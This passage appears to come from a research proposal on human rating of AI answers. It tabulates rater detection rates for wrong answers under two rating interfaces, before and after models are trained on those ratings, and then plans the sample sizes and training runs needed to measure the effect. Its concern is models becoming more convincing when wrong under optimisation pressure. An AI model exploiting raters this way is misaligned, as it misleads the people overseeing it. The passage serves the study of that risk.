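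| Raters and model | Hit rate | False positive rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface, before training | 85% | 60% | 0.78 |
| New method, before training | 85% | 40% | 1.29 |
| Ordinary interface, model trained on ordinary ratings | 85% | 75% | 0.36 |
| New method, model trained on its ratings: benefit survives | 85% | 45% | 1.16 |
| New method, model trained on its ratings: benefit mostly lost | 85% | 70% | 0.51 |

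The researchers should also count how many wrong answers raters approve. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong and raters approve 60% of those answers, they approve 30 errors. If better training leaves only 20 wrong answers, these may be the hardest to spot, and raters might approve 75% of them. The false positive rate has then risen, but the number of approved errors has fallen to 15. Comparing the models on questions that both get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, would show whether the errors themselves have become more convincing.

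The researchers would need about 400 independent verdicts on wrong answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false positive rate from 60% to 50%. They would need more if, as is usual, some verdicts come from the same rater or concern the same answer, because those verdicts are not independent. They would also need several training runs per method, since two runs on the same ratings can produce different models. Testing each model at several points during training would show whether an early benefit disappears as optimisation pressure increases.
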